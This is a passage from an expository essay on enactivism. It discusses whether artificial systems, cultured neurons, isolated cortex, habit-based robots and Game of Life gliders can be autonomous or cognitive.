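Also in 2004, the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi and the philosopher Michel Bitbol took a position between Maturana and Varela's view that living and knowing are the same and Bourgine and Stewart's view that either can occur without the other. They broadly accepted Bourgine and Stewart's definition of cognition, provided that sensing and acting include an extended form of homeostasis, in which a system keeps its internal conditions steady. But they held that even minimal cognition requires a system both to constitute its own identity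 and to interact dynamically with its environment. They considered autopoiesis necessary for cognition but not sufficient, because it can provide the identity without guaranteeing that kind of interaction.

Bourgine (2010) kept the definition and repeated that a system can be autopoietic without being cognitive, and vice versa. In the same abstract, Bourgine says that autopoiesis is not enough to characterize life and proposes cognition as an additional criterion. This is closer to the view of Froese and Ziemke, who identify life with constitutive autonomy plus adaptivity, but they and Bourgine still disagree about the robot.

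### Six types of system

Froese and Ziemke classify artificial systems by how they exist and how they interact. Type I systems continue to exist whatever they do, while Type II systems exist only through their own activity. A letter added to the type marks the kind of interaction, with (a) for minimal interaction, (b) for a sensorimotor loop and (c) for active regulation of that loop.

| Type | Existence depends on the system's own activity? | Interaction | Example |
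|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | No | Minimal | An expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a user's questions |
| Ib | No | Sensorimotor loop | Brooks's mobile robots |
| Ic | No | Regulates its loop | A simulated robot with homeostatic neurons |
| IIa | Yes | Minimal | The model cell that repairs its membrane |
| IIb | Yes | Sensorimotor loop | A simulated cell that moves toward its food |
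| IIc | Yes | Regulates its loop | No artificial example when they wrote |

The Type II examples are models, and Froese and Ziemke note that enactivists disagree about whether a simulation of an autonomous system can itself be autonomous. The bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola*, which lives in almost unchanging surroundings and has very little ability to adapt, is close to a natural example of Type IIa.

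Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki built the Type IIb cell by extending the early computer model of autopoiesis that Varela had helped to create. They added rules that let the membrane take in new links, drop links at its corners and shift into empty neighboring spaces. The cell wandered at random in uniform surroundings, but when its raw material was more concentrated in one direction, it moved that way. This movement resulted from the way the membrane broke and repaired itself, although nobody had programmed the cell to look for food. Rounder cells moved faster than spiky ones.

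Froese and Ziemke regard this as a minimal model of a goal that belongs to the system itself. It is a better case than the robot on the table because the same process that moves the cell also keeps it in existence. But the cell lacks the separate steering mechanism that the bacterium *E. coli* has, and it cannot change its own way of moving. To bring the model closer to Type IIc, they suggest letting the cell control how often links drop out of its membrane, which would affect its shape and therefore its speed.

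### A robot that recovers from swapped sensors

The most instructive Type I example is a robot that Di Paolo simulated in 2000. It was inspired by people's ability to adapt, after some initial disorientation, to goggles that distort their vision. Evolution can hardly have prepared people for goggles, so the ability probably reflects something more general about how organisms work. The psychologist James Taylor had explained it with Ashby's idea of ultrastability. On this account, the goggles upset processes in the body that are normally stable, and those processes keep changing until they become stable again.

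Di Paolo's robot had a light sensor on each side and a small neural network as its controller. Froese and Ziemke describe its task as approaching a light that appeared at a random place. After a while the light vanished and another appeared some distance away, and this repeated until the trial ended.

Each artificial neuron also had a target range for its firing rate. If a neuron fired too much or too little, a rule changed the strength of its incoming connections. Artificial evolution shaped this rule by favoring robots that both approached the lights and kept their neurons within range.

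Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, which no robot had experienced during its evolution. At first the robots turned away from the light. Some of them, however, eventually started approaching it again. Froese and Ziemke explain the recovery in steps:

1. With its sensors swapped, the robot avoids the light.
2. The unusual pattern of stimulation pushes the neurons' firing rates out of range.
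3. The connections start to change, and they go on changing until the rates are back in range.
4. Evolution has linked stable firing with approaching lights, so the connections that restore the firing rates also tend to restore the behavior.

The same mechanism let the robots recover from several other disruptions they had never encountered, which is impressive because no one had programmed or selected them to do so. It shows that a network can adapt to new problems through internal regulation and feedback through the environment.

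Froese and Ziemke nevertheless classify the robot as Type Ic because its limits of viability come from outside. The robot's existence does not depend on how fast its neurons fire. The link between stable firing and good behavior is also largely arbitrary. A network could evolve whose neurons return to their range while the robot keeps avoiding the light, and its regulation would still count as successful because the firing rates had been restored. Froese and Ziemke say that later designs have reduced this problem but that designs of this kind can never fully eliminate it.

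The robot also does not meet Di Paolo's later definition of adaptivity, which requires a system to act before it reaches its limit. The robot's connections change only after a neuron has gone past its limit. An organism that waited this long would be dead, but the robot can wait because going out of range does it no harm.

### A robot that eats

A robot that runs on food might seem to have more at stake. In 2006 Chris Melhuish and colleagues described EcoBot-II, a robot powered by fuel cells containing live microbes. The microbes break down unrefined plant or animal matter, and the fuel cells turn some of the released energy into electricity.

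Froese and Ziemke ask whether EcoBot-II would have a metabolism if it could gather enough food to keep itself running. An ordinary robot that runs out of charge stops until someone recharges it. EcoBot-II is slightly more precarious because its microbes can die, but its designers still imposed its need for energy. The food powers the robot's movements but doesn't make or renew its wheels, circuits or casing. Melhuish and colleagues themselves described it as a symbiosis between microbes and a robot, and Froese and Ziemke agree.

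The robot can't forage without the microbes, and the microbes can't survive unless the robot forages, so foraging and energy production would depend on each other. Both would stop if the robot failed to find food. Froese and Ziemke also suggest that these two processes could form an autonomous system, even though the robot by itself would not be one. The system would be a pattern of activity that includes the robot's surroundings.

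Froese and Ziemke thus concede that something self-generated and precarious could arise in what the robot does, even though it would still not manufacture its parts. The same reasoning would apply to the energy-seeking Turing machine that Villalobos and Dewhurst later imagined. Froese and Ziemke object to existing robots on the grounds that a loop between sensors and motors is not enough, but they allow that some larger loop that includes a machine might be.

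### Must the system be alive?

Froese and Ziemke leave open whether metabolism is the only form of "being by doing", and they do not say that only a metabolizing system can have a perspective. Their definition of constitutive autonomy builds on Varela's organizational closure, which he intended to cover the nervous system as well as the cell. They also speculate that an autonomous system could arise from the interaction of several machines that are each only Type I.

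This generality makes their position more interesting for artificial networks, but it weakens the support they can draw from Jonas. His argument was about organisms, whose whole existence is at stake. It is not obvious that other self-sustaining patterns have concerns of their own. A conversation, for example, is precarious because it ends if the speakers lose interest, and in a loose sense it produces itself because each remark prompts another. But the concerns belong to the people in it. If a conversation counts as constitutively autonomous, then constitutive autonomy is not enough for a concern. Otherwise, Froese and Ziemke need to explain what a conversation lacks, and the obvious candidate is a living body.

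The difficulty is partly that no accepted test for autonomy exists outside chemistry, and progress toward one has been slow. In 2026 Rubin and colleagues still described organizational closure as "theoretically elusive". Without an accepted test, it is equally hard to use the autonomy requirement as a reason for excluding a particular network or for including one.

Froese and Ziemke claim only that constitutive autonomy and adaptivity are necessary for a system to be an agent with purposes. They expect enactivists to add requirements as they study emotion, goals and social life. Elsewhere, however, they adapt from Thompson a series of steps from life to mind, which they call a hypothesis. In these steps, life is autonomy plus adaptivity, sense-making arises from an adaptive identity and its world, and sense-making is cognition. Taken literally, this makes autonomy and adaptivity sufficient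 for basic cognition. If the hypothesis is correct, a Type IIc machine would be cognitive and, by the hypothesis's definition of life, also alive.

The nervous system might fit Froese and Ziemke's scheme in two ways. It might be an autonomous system in its own right, with an identity that its activity generates. That would help the closure reading, provided that neural activity is precarious in the required sense. Or it might be the means by which a living body regulates itself. Froese and Ziemke cite Barandiaran and Moreno's argument that adaptivity needs a dedicated mechanism not directly involved in metabolic self-production, since a regulator has to be distinct from what it regulates. In an animal, the nervous system does much of this regulating. On this organism reading, the body would supply the standard of better and worse, and the nervous system would act on it. Froese and Ziemke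 do not choose between the two readings. They reproduce a diagram by Maturana and Varela in which one closed system contains another, and say only that the inner one could be the nervous system.

### What they have written since

Ziemke continued to emphasize the living body in *The Body of Knowledge* (2016), which criticizes the common view in robotics that the body is an interface connecting computations to the world. The alternative view is that an organism's regulation of its own internal state underlies both its interaction with the world and its thinking. Ziemke suggests modeling organisms as layers of such regulation, which is closer to adaptivity than to self-production.

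Froese took a stricter view for a time. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2014), a review of a book by Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, he says that only living beings can be described as having even basic minds, however intelligent a robot appears and even if artificial evolution has shaped its behavior. Froese and Ziemke had been more open in the 2009 paper, where they required a self-generated identity "at some level of description".

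The review also rejects functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system's states are organized and not on what the system is made of. Froese follows Di Paolo in arguing that precariousness is the fact that none of the material's useful features will last, not another feature that an engineer could copy into a different material. But computer chips wear out too, so impermanence alone does not separate organisms from machines. Organisms differ because they continually replace their own failing parts, but that seems to be a fact about their organization. A functionalist could accept it and ask for a machine that does the same.

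Five years later, in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics: Still with Us after All These Years*, Froese and Taguchi (2019) called for a revised concept of nature, drawing mainly on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. They described this as a small step for a science already used to unpredictable phenomena, but acknowledged that it has profound implications for our understanding of reality.

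Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, return to the two design principles and report that machines which physically produce their own identity have proved difficult to build. They turn to another strategy that Di Paolo proposed in 2003, which aims for robots whose patterns of sensing and moving sustain one another, much as habits do. They call this sensorimotor autonomy and say that it can ground values and goals in much the same way as biological autonomy does in living things. This position is more favorable to artificial agents than the 2014 review, and it develops the suggestion in the EcoBot-II discussion that autonomy might arise in what a machine does.

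In their 2022 paper, Kiverstein and colleagues propose to model such agents with the free energy principle, a mathematical framework in which organisms act to stay in the states one would expect of them. They admit that the framework also applies to pendulums that swing in time with each other, so they single out systems that choose actions according to what they expect to happen, such as a simulated bacterium that learns to swim toward food. Critics, including Froese in other work, object that the framework leaves out the way an organism's history changes it. Others argue that its mathematics treats a system and its environment symmetrically, whereas an agent is supposed to regulate its relationship with its environment. Kiverstein and colleagues think these objections can be met, but say that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the formal models that would show it.

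## Does the nervous system maintain itself, or does the body maintain it?

Froese and Ziemke left open whether the nervous system is autonomous in its own right or is a way for a living body to regulate itself. The answer depends partly on whether neural activity is precarious, a condition enactivists now require of any autonomous system.

### Why enactivists added precariousness

Closure alone is easy to find. *The Enactive Approach* gives the example of a cellular automaton in equilibrium. Each cell keeps its state because others keep theirs, so the dependencies form a closed but trivial network. In 2009 Di Paolo therefore defined an autonomous system as one whose processes generate and sustain an identity "under precarious circumstances". Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer repeat that definition in *Laying down a forking path* (2022).

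Every material thing eventually wears out, so precariousness has to mean more than impermanence. In *The Enactive Approach*, a process is precarious if it would stop without the network, even with outside support still in place.

Two playing cards leaning against each other illustrate the test. If someone removes either card, the other falls, so the standing of each is precarious. A card with a wall behind it may stay up when the other is removed, in which case its standing is not precarious. An observer who looked only at the cards would miss this difference.

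A system can pass the test even if it needs things from outside. Plants need sunlight, which does not depend on them, but sunlight alone would not keep a plant's processes going.

The result of the test can depend on what one counts as part of the system. In Bittorio, Varela's ring of simulated cells, a stable pattern would break up if someone held most of the cells in other states. But the cells' update rules would stay the same whatever happened to the pattern. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, study this kind of dependence in a glider from the Game of Life. They distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. These types differ in which aspects of a system are fixed by definition and which emerge, and so can disintegrate without upkeep.

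Villalobos and Dewhurst note that enactivists regard the nervous system, cells and ecological networks as precarious, though not necessarily at the same level. One can test for precariousness in neurons as cells, in the connections between them and in their patterns of activity.

### Neurons as cells

Mature neurons generally survive when deep anesthesia nearly stops their electrical activity, as long as blood keeps reaching them. Most of them therefore fail the test as cells, because outside support is enough to keep them alive.

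Some young neurons do depend on activity to survive. When experimenters remove a young chicken's inner ear, a group of neurons in the brainstem loses its input, and about 25% to 30% of them die within days, though most survive. Silencing the auditory nerve with a drug sets off the same early changes in these cells, which suggests that the loss of activity harms them, and not just the injury.

In other cases, blocking activity saves neurons. About half of the motor neurons in a chick embryo's spinal cord normally die before hatching, but many more survive if a drug paralyzes the embryo's muscles. These neurons need substances from the muscles, and paralysis seems to help the neurons get them. Their survival therefore depends on the body as well as on other neurons.

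Breathing complicates the result because the nervous system drives the chest muscles. If all neural activity ceased, an animal would stop breathing and its neurons would soon die. *The Enactive Approach* asks what would happen in the circumstances that the network's absence creates, which would normally include suffocation. In that sense neurons do depend on the network, but the loop that sustains them runs through the lungs, heart and blood, so the organism passes the test rather than the nervous system. If a ventilator takes over the breathing, the neurons can survive without the network's activity.

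Defenders of the closure reading can accept this, because they already hold that the body supplies fuel and repairs. But they can't then argue that the nervous system has a stake in its own activity on the grounds that its cells would die without that activity. On the organism reading, the animal has the stake, and the nervous system helps protect it.

### Connections between neurons

The connections between neurons depend on activity more than the neurons themselves do. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens for two or three months. When they opened it, almost none of the cells they recorded in the visual cortex responded to that eye, although the cells still responded to the other one. Closing an adult cat's eye had little effect.

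When Hubel and Wiesel closed both eyes, many more cells kept their responses than when they closed only one. Disuse alone therefore doesn't explain the damage from closing one eye. The closed eye's connections seem to have lost a competition with those from the open eye, which were more active.

Synapses can form without normal signaling. Mouse neurons that lack two of the proteins needed to release neurotransmitter still form normal numbers of synapses in culture. Established connections can also survive a pause in activity. In some heart operations, doctors cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, yet the patients generally wake with their old memories.

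Connections between neurons need constant upkeep because cells replace most of the proteins in a synapse within days or weeks. Neurons rebuild the connections using energy from the blood, while neural activity influences which ones grow and which shrink. Connections therefore meet the test of self-maintenance only partly, and mainly over long periods or early in life.

This partial pass gives the closure reading some support, because neural activity helps maintain the structure that channels later activity. But showing that the brain is "plastic" doesn't settle the question, because a process can reshape a structure without being what keeps it in existence.

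### Patterns of activity

The nervous system comes closest to maintaining itself at the level of activity. When an animal follows a moving object with its eyes, for example, many neurons coordinate their firing. If most of them fell silent, some of the others might still fire spontaneously, but the coordinated pattern would end, even with a normal blood supply.

*The Enactive Approach* supports treating the nervous system as autonomous, although it doesn't examine these levels separately. A note in it describes the human body as containing several overlapping autonomous systems, including the nervous and immune systems, and adds that their closed networks can incorporate parts from outside the organism, such as neural prosthetics. An autonomous network therefore doesn't have to be made entirely of living material.

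If self-sustaining activity can provide a standard of success and failure, neural patterns might have norms of their own. This would support the closure reading and fit Barandiaran and Moreno's argument that neural activity is largely decoupled from metabolism.

But a pattern in a simulated recurrent network can also end when someone silences most of its units. At the level of activity patterns, the brain meets the test for operational closure in much the same way as Bittorio. Enactivists can exclude Bittorio on the grounds that its rules do not depend on its patterns. They then have to ask whether the brain's neurons and connections depend on its patterns, since living neurons and many of their connections also persist when a pattern ends. Unlike Bittorio's patterns, which never change its rules, neural activity gradually changes those connections.

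### Neurons in a simulated game

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew neurons outside the body, on chips that could record and stimulate their activity. The neurons came from mouse embryos and from human stem cells. Such cultures can live for months in a nutrient-rich liquid. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the experiment, reports about a million cells per chip.

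The system, called DishBrain, connected each culture to a version of the arcade game *Pong*, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. It worked as follows:

1. Eight electrodes stimulated a "sensory" area, with the location and rate of the pulses indicating where the ball was.
2. A computer measured activity in designated "motor" areas and moved the paddle up or down accordingly.
3. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same brief burst, lasting a tenth of a second.
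4. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

Kagan and colleagues were testing the free energy principle's prediction that the cultured neurons should come to avoid actions that lead to unpredictable input. They did not reward the neurons with food or a chemical.

The main comparison covered 399 sessions. In 239 of them, 20 cultures played the game with feedback. The controls were 80 sessions with liquid but no cells, 42 in which living cultures moved the paddle without information about the ball, and 38 in which random noise moved the paddle. Kagan and colleagues compared average rally length in the first five minutes with the last fifteen.

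Only the cultures that played with feedback improved. Those made from human cells began worse than the mouse cultures and some of the controls, but by the end both kinds outperformed every control group. Further experiments indicated that learning required structured feedback about the results of the culture's activity. The evidence for adaptation is good, although many of the 239 sessions came from the same cultures, so they were not all independent tests.

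The word "sentience" in the paper's title caused more dispute. Kagan and colleagues used it to mean being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In 2023 a group of neuroscientists objected in the same journal that the results did not justify claims of sentience or intelligence. The DishBrain team published a reply about the meaning of the term.

The critics were right that "sentient" ordinarily implies a capacity to feel. Di Paolo's simulated robot, which recovered after he swapped its sensors, also responded to sensory signals and adjusted itself internally. It could count as sentient by the narrow definition, but its recovery is no evidence that it felt anything.

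*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares the cultures' learning efficiency with that of deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial network learns from rewards. The experiments use both mouse and human cells to check whether the learning effects hold across species. Learning efficiency is separate from self-maintenance, however, since a system can learn quickly while something else keeps it running.

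Kagan and colleagues did not set out to test Varela's closure, so any conclusion about it from their work is an inference. Activity in a culture circulates among its neurons and through the game, so anyone who holds the closure reading has reason to consider the culture cognitive. On the organism reading, the culture is not cognitive, because the liquid feeds the cells whether they hit or miss the ball, and there is no animal for which hitting it could be good or bad.

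Whether a culture's pattern of firing persists might still depend on how the culture plays the game. A miss may disrupt the current pattern while a hit leaves it mostly intact, so that patterns that produce hits last longer. The experiment does not establish this mechanism, but if it is correct, the game helps sustain the patterns while the liquid sustains the cells. The culture would then resemble an ordinary nervous system, with the liquid in place of the body.

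### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

In hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the connections between the diseased cortex and the rest of the brain but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The disconnected cortex can no longer move the body or receive signals from the senses, except in some cases from smell, so it loses the loop through the world. The body still supports it, so its neurons stay alive and connected to one another.

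In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) selected ten children from the past records of a hospital in Milan. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of one in the other three. The researchers compared two scalp recordings of each child's electrical brain activity while awake, one from the year before surgery and one from at least six months after it. The two recordings were 20 months apart on average, according to Scientific American.

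They measured slow waves, with frequencies between 0.5 and 2 cycles per second, and the balance between slow and fast activity. If the power P of the signal falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f^β, then

log P = c − β log f,

where c is a constant. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −β, which the researchers call the spectral exponent. A steeper slope means that slow activity makes up more of the signal. Earlier research had found that it becomes steeper as people lose consciousness.

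After surgery, slow waves became prominent in the isolated cortex, and the slope reached values typical of deep anesthesia and the vegetative state. Compared with recordings from other children, the slope in the isolated cortex matched deep sleep, while the slope in the connected hemisphere matched wakefulness. Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced.

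Evidence from brain scans had been less clear. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) found coordinated networks within the disconnected hemispheres of two children. A classifier matched the activity there most closely to that of patients in a minimally conscious state. A larger study later found all the usual resting networks in disconnected hemispheres, which raised the possibility of an "island of awareness" with experiences such as dreams. But Colombo and colleagues point out that these networks can also persist in coma and under general anesthesia.

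Slow waves also don't settle whether an isolated hemisphere is conscious, because people sometimes have experiences in deep sleep. The study was small and involved cortex that was already diseased, and an isolated hemisphere can't report any experience. The researchers can't yet explain why the slow waves persist, according to the journal's press release, carried in Scimex's *What happens to the part of the brain disconnected by epilepsy surgery?*

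The study is about awareness, so applying it to Varela's theory requires a further inference. The study shows that cortical activity can continue for years without the loop through muscles and senses. The cells survive without that loop, but the tissue's waking pattern of activity disappears. This suggests that waking patterns are precarious and that the network supporting them extends beyond the isolated cortex.

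The result counts against the idea that closed activity inside the cortex is enough for a waking mind, though Varela did not believe this either. However, the operation also separates the cortex from the brainstem and thalamus, which normally help keep it awake. Losing their input might explain the slow waves, even if losing the loop through the world plays no part. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious even though they can hardly move or act on the world.

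A lack of awareness would not show a lack of cognition in the enactive sense, which concerns how a system regulates itself. On the organism reading, isolated cortex is not cognitive, because it no longer helps the animal deal with its surroundings. Defenders of the closure reading who require both loops would say the same, so the operation gives no reason to prefer one reading over the other. The two readings differ more clearly over DishBrain, which restores a loop without restoring an organism. Both cases involve living cells, so neither can show what closure would achieve in a network that isn't alive.

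### Is precariousness enough?

In *Every body's gotta eat*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Nave (2022) argues that even closure among precarious processes does not distinguish organisms from machines. One example is a robot that plays swingball, a game with a ball tied to a pole. The robot hits the ball whenever it comes past. If the robot stopped, the ball would slow down and hang from its string, and nothing would then trigger the robot's stroke.

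Each process stops without the other, so together they meet the requirement of precarious closure. If the robot also adjusts its stroke to the wind, the system begins to look adaptive. Nave thinks calling the system an agent would be a mistake, and adds that tornadoes and the water cycle would also meet the requirement.

Nave objects that neither the robot nor the ball helps secure the electricity the game depends on, and that both remain intact when the game stops.

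Another of Nave's examples is the control center of Britain's electricity grid, which matches supply to demand and itself runs on electricity. If it failed to match them, it would stop working once its backup generators ran out. But its wires and transistors would survive the blackout and could start again when power returned, whereas a cell without energy eventually falls apart. Villalobos and Dewhurst's energy-seeking Turing machine differs from a cell in the same way, unless it also rebuilds its parts.

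An enactivist could reply that the robot's arm and program are part of the system, so the test should apply to them too. They would persist without the ball, so the game would fail the test, just as Bittorio does if its rules count as part of the system. The reply is fair, but an enactivist who makes it accepts most of Nave's point, because the test then requires a system's structure to depend on its activity.

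Nave proposes to make this requirement explicit by adopting the stricter notion of closure that Gambarotto and Mossio use. Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno developed this notion as closure of constraints. A constraint, such as an enzyme, channels a process while staying the same over the relevant period. Closure requires each constraint in a set to depend directly on at least one other in the set and to enable at least one other.

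One fragile part is not enough to make a system self-maintaining. Nave imagines a water wheel that powers a digger, which keeps reopening the collapsing channel that brings water to the wheel. The channel depends on the activity it makes possible, but the wheel and the digger would last without that activity. In a cell, the enzymes and the membrane all need the metabolism they help sustain.

Following Moreno and Mossio, Nave treats the nervous system as part of the organism's closed organization. Neural signals don't directly build or repair the body, but they guide movements that find food and avoid danger. Nave says that a group of neurons is liable to be rewired if it doesn't produce behavior that supports metabolism. This is too strong, since people can keep harmful habits for decades. It is more plausible that the brain's wiring can serve other ends for a long time, but only while the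 body stays alive.

By this stricter standard, the nervous system doesn't maintain itself, because the body has to supply the materials and energy to rebuild neural connections. Nave's criterion therefore favors the organism reading, if having goals requires a system to maintain its own structure. Someone who rejects that premise can still hold that neural activity is cognitive in its own right, but must then explain why its patterns have goals and the swingball game doesn't.

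## Can an artificial network maintain itself without being alive?

An intermediate position combines parts of the closure reading and the organism reading. On this view, cognition requires self-maintenance, but a system can maintain a way of behaving instead of a metabolism. An artificial network might then be cognitive without being alive, if some of its behavior sustained itself.

### Habits that keep themselves going

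Xabier Barandiaran argued for this position in "Autonomy and Enactivism" (2017). He thought enactivists had too often equated autonomy with autopoiesis, which explains little about how an animal perceives and acts. He looked instead for closure in patterns of activity that span the brain, body and surroundings. He called this sensorimotor autonomy, and its basic unit is the habit.

Barandiaran uses "habit" to mean a pattern of behavior that stabilizes, and is stabilized by, the mechanisms that produce it. Psychologists often use the word differently, for the probability that a stimulus will trigger a response. An example of a habit in Barandiaran's sense is a pianist playing a piece every week, which strengthens the neural connections that make playing it possible. If the pianist stops for several years, the connections weaken and the pianist can no longer play the piece.

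In *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Thomas Buhrmann developed this into an account of agents as networks of such patterns. Suppose someone runs before breakfast. The run makes them tired by ten at night, going to bed early makes it easier to get up, and getting up early leaves time for the run. Each habit lasts partly because of the others, and a few late nights can undo them all. An event can therefore be good or bad for the network even if it makes no difference to the person's survival. According to *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, such norms show up in behavior, for example, when people prefer habitual and comfortable ways of reaching a goal over others that work equally well.

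This partly answers Nave's swingball example. When the robot stops hitting the ball, its arm and program stay as they were, whereas a pianist who stops playing gradually loses the ability to play. The structure behind a habit depends at least partly on carrying out the habit. A smoker's habit, like a hunger strike, can also go against the body's needs.

### A robot controlled by its own past

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, simulated a robot whose only controller is a record of what it has done before. They compare the record to a field of grass where walkers wear a path that is easier to walk on, so more walkers use it.

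At any moment the robot is in some sensorimotor state, which is a list of the current values of all its sensors and motors, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The controller works as follows:

1. As the robot moves, the program records a series of "nodes". Each node stores a state, the direction and speed at which that state was changing, and a weight that starts at 0. The program adds a node only where it has few already.
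2. After a short delay, the node begins to influence the motors. Without the delay, the latest movement would drown out older ones.
3. When the robot comes near the recorded state again, the node pushes the motors to change as they did before. It also pulls the robot toward the recorded state, which helps to correct small deviations.
4. The node's weight rises when the robot is close to the recorded state and falls when it is not.

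The rule for the weight w is

dw/dt = −1 + 10d,

where d is 1 when the robot's state matches the node's exactly, and drops quickly toward 0 as the two move apart. A node that the robot never revisits loses 1 unit of weight per unit of time. While the robot is exactly in the recorded state, the node gains 9. The robot therefore has to spend about a tenth of its time there to keep the weight steady. A new node has an influence of 1, and frequent visits can raise this toward 2. After 1,000 time units without a visit, the influence of a new node falls to about 0.15.

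In the simplest experiment, the robot moved along a line with a lamp on it. For 20 time units, a training program drove it back and forth on one side of the lamp. When the habit-based controller took over, the robot kept moving back and forth at about the same rate, over the same stretch of the line. Egbert and Barandiaran then moved it back to its starting point, and it quickly resumed the pattern.

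They next gave the robot two wheels and two light sensors, and trained it either to approach a lamp or to avoid it. Every 50 time units they moved the robot to a random place. The trained behavior lasted longer than unvisited nodes would have remained effective, because it kept bringing the robot back to the recorded states. This is their first clear example of a habit that maintains itself.

The last experiment had no training. Egbert and Barandiaran filled the record with 5,000 nodes generated by random walks, and the robot still settled into repeated patterns, such as circling the lamp in a square with rounded corners. They sorted one robot's patterns into five kinds by eye. Some patterns would continue forever, but others caused their own end. One robot turned in tight loops that drifted closer to the lamp until the robot reached new states, where a different set of nodes began to control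 it.

### How a habit dies

Egbert and Barandiaran stress that a habit includes the behavior as well as the nodes, and therefore also the robot's body and surroundings. If something prevents the behavior for long enough, the nodes fade and the habit ceases to exist, much as convection cells in a pan of oil disappear when someone turns off the heat.

Their equations suggest a slightly different account. The motors follow a weighted average of the nearby nodes, so the behavior would stay the same if every node faded equally. Fading changes the behavior only when other nodes are stronger. A habit in this model therefore disappears when another pattern displaces it, and disuse makes that easier. A path across a field is more fragile, because the grass grows back even if no new path replaces it.

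Later models support the claim that habits depend on bodies as well as on controllers. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* compares simulated robots with visual and auditory sensors. Each kind of sensor allows a different set of self-stabilizing habits, so robots with the same sense develop similar habits. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* describes another habit-based robot controller and gives habits the role in cognitive life that the autopoietic cell has in biological life.

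The comparison with a cell credits the 2014 robot with too much. A path in a field also persists because people use it, but nobody thinks it matters to the path whether they do. To have norms of its own, a robot would probably need habits that support one another and some way of protecting them. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether one habit is enough for autonomy or whether it takes "a full self-regulating ecology" of them. They also left for later work how well habits can adapt to threats to their own persistence. The model does show that behavior can sustain the structure that produces it, which a fixed program running in a loop does not do.

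### Agents that are not organisms

Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2024) that an autonomous agent need not be biologically alive. The argument relies on three conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009, none of which refers to life. An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be a source of its own activity, and regulate that activity according to norms. A Parkinson's tremor, for example, comes from within the person but does not count as the person's action, because it doesn't serve any norm.

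Tomczyk applies them to a person using a smartphone to solve a problem. The phone's output affects what the person does next, and the person's actions affect the phone, so the two form a single system with a goal that neither would reach alone. Tomczyk treats some groups the same way. Members can create norms through conversation, and those norms then shape what the members do. Neither the group nor the system of person and phone is an organism.

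However, both examples contain organisms, and Tomczyk accepts that these organisms allow the larger systems to meet the conditions. The examples therefore show that an agent need not be alive as a whole, but they do not show that an agent could exist without living parts. The argument from the nervous system has the same gap. Tomczyk sets wholly artificial agents aside as a separate problem, and suggests only in closing that one might someday function like an organism without being biologically alive.

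The examples also depend on where an observer draws the boundary. When a cat pulls her kitten closer to keep it warm, the kitten is not the source of its own movement. But if we treat the cat and kitten as one system, as the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins suggested, the source is inside that system. This flexibility, which Tomczyk welcomes, makes agents easier to find but weakens the requirement that an agent be an individual in its own right.

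### A pattern with its own limits

A glider in the Game of Life has no living parts, and an experimenter does not separately choose its limits of viability. In empty surroundings, the glider regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along its path. The grid doesn't move, so different cells make up the glider as it travels, while its organization stays the same. Certain inactive cells around the active ones act as a kind of boundary, and Beer's *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* counts them as part of the glider too, because the next shape will not form unless they are off.

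Another 24 cells surround this unit. Since each can be on or off, there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible surroundings. Beer tested all of them on the two shapes that a glider alternates between, which he calls the wedge and the rocket. The wedge survives one step in 72,440 of them and the rocket in 22,496, so more than 99% are fatal to each shape. If the rest of the grid is empty, only 2,241 of the wedge's 72,440 leave a glider that lasts more than ten steps.

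In 2024 Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, showed how to work out these limits from the glider's organization. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They listed the local processes that turn cells on, turn them off or keep them as they are, and recorded which processes make which others possible. The result is a network of 352 processes with 5,912 links. Of these processes, 32 involve only waste that the glider leaves behind, and so lie outside its closure.
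2. They reconstructed the arrangement of the processes in space from the links alone.
3. From this arrangement they derived every change in its surroundings that a glider can survive, and the shape it takes afterward.
4. They divided all arrangements of a 78-cell region into those with no glider at the center, those whose glider will last at least one more step and those whose glider is about to perish.

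This answers part of Froese and Ziemke's objection to the robot on the table, whose experimenter could add any constraint. Nobody has to define failure for the glider, because its limits follow from the game's rules and its own organization. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that the observer still has some influence. They count a glider as gone if anything disrupts its organization, but someone else might count it as surviving if it re-formed immediately.

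The glider still does not regulate itself in Di Paolo's sense. Beer and colleagues point out that it cannot sense the outermost cells of the region, although these help determine how close it is to destruction. In the earlier paper, Beer questioned whether enactivists need to add adaptivity to autopoiesis. Different surroundings leave the glider in different states, some of which make it more vulnerable to what comes next. Beer argued that these differences are implicitly different valuations of its situation.

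Some states are safer than others, since the wedge survives in more than three times as many surroundings as the rocket. But the glider doesn't act on this difference. Left undisturbed, it changes from the sturdier shape to the more fragile one at every other step. A bacterium that responded to sugar this way would swim away from food as often as toward it.

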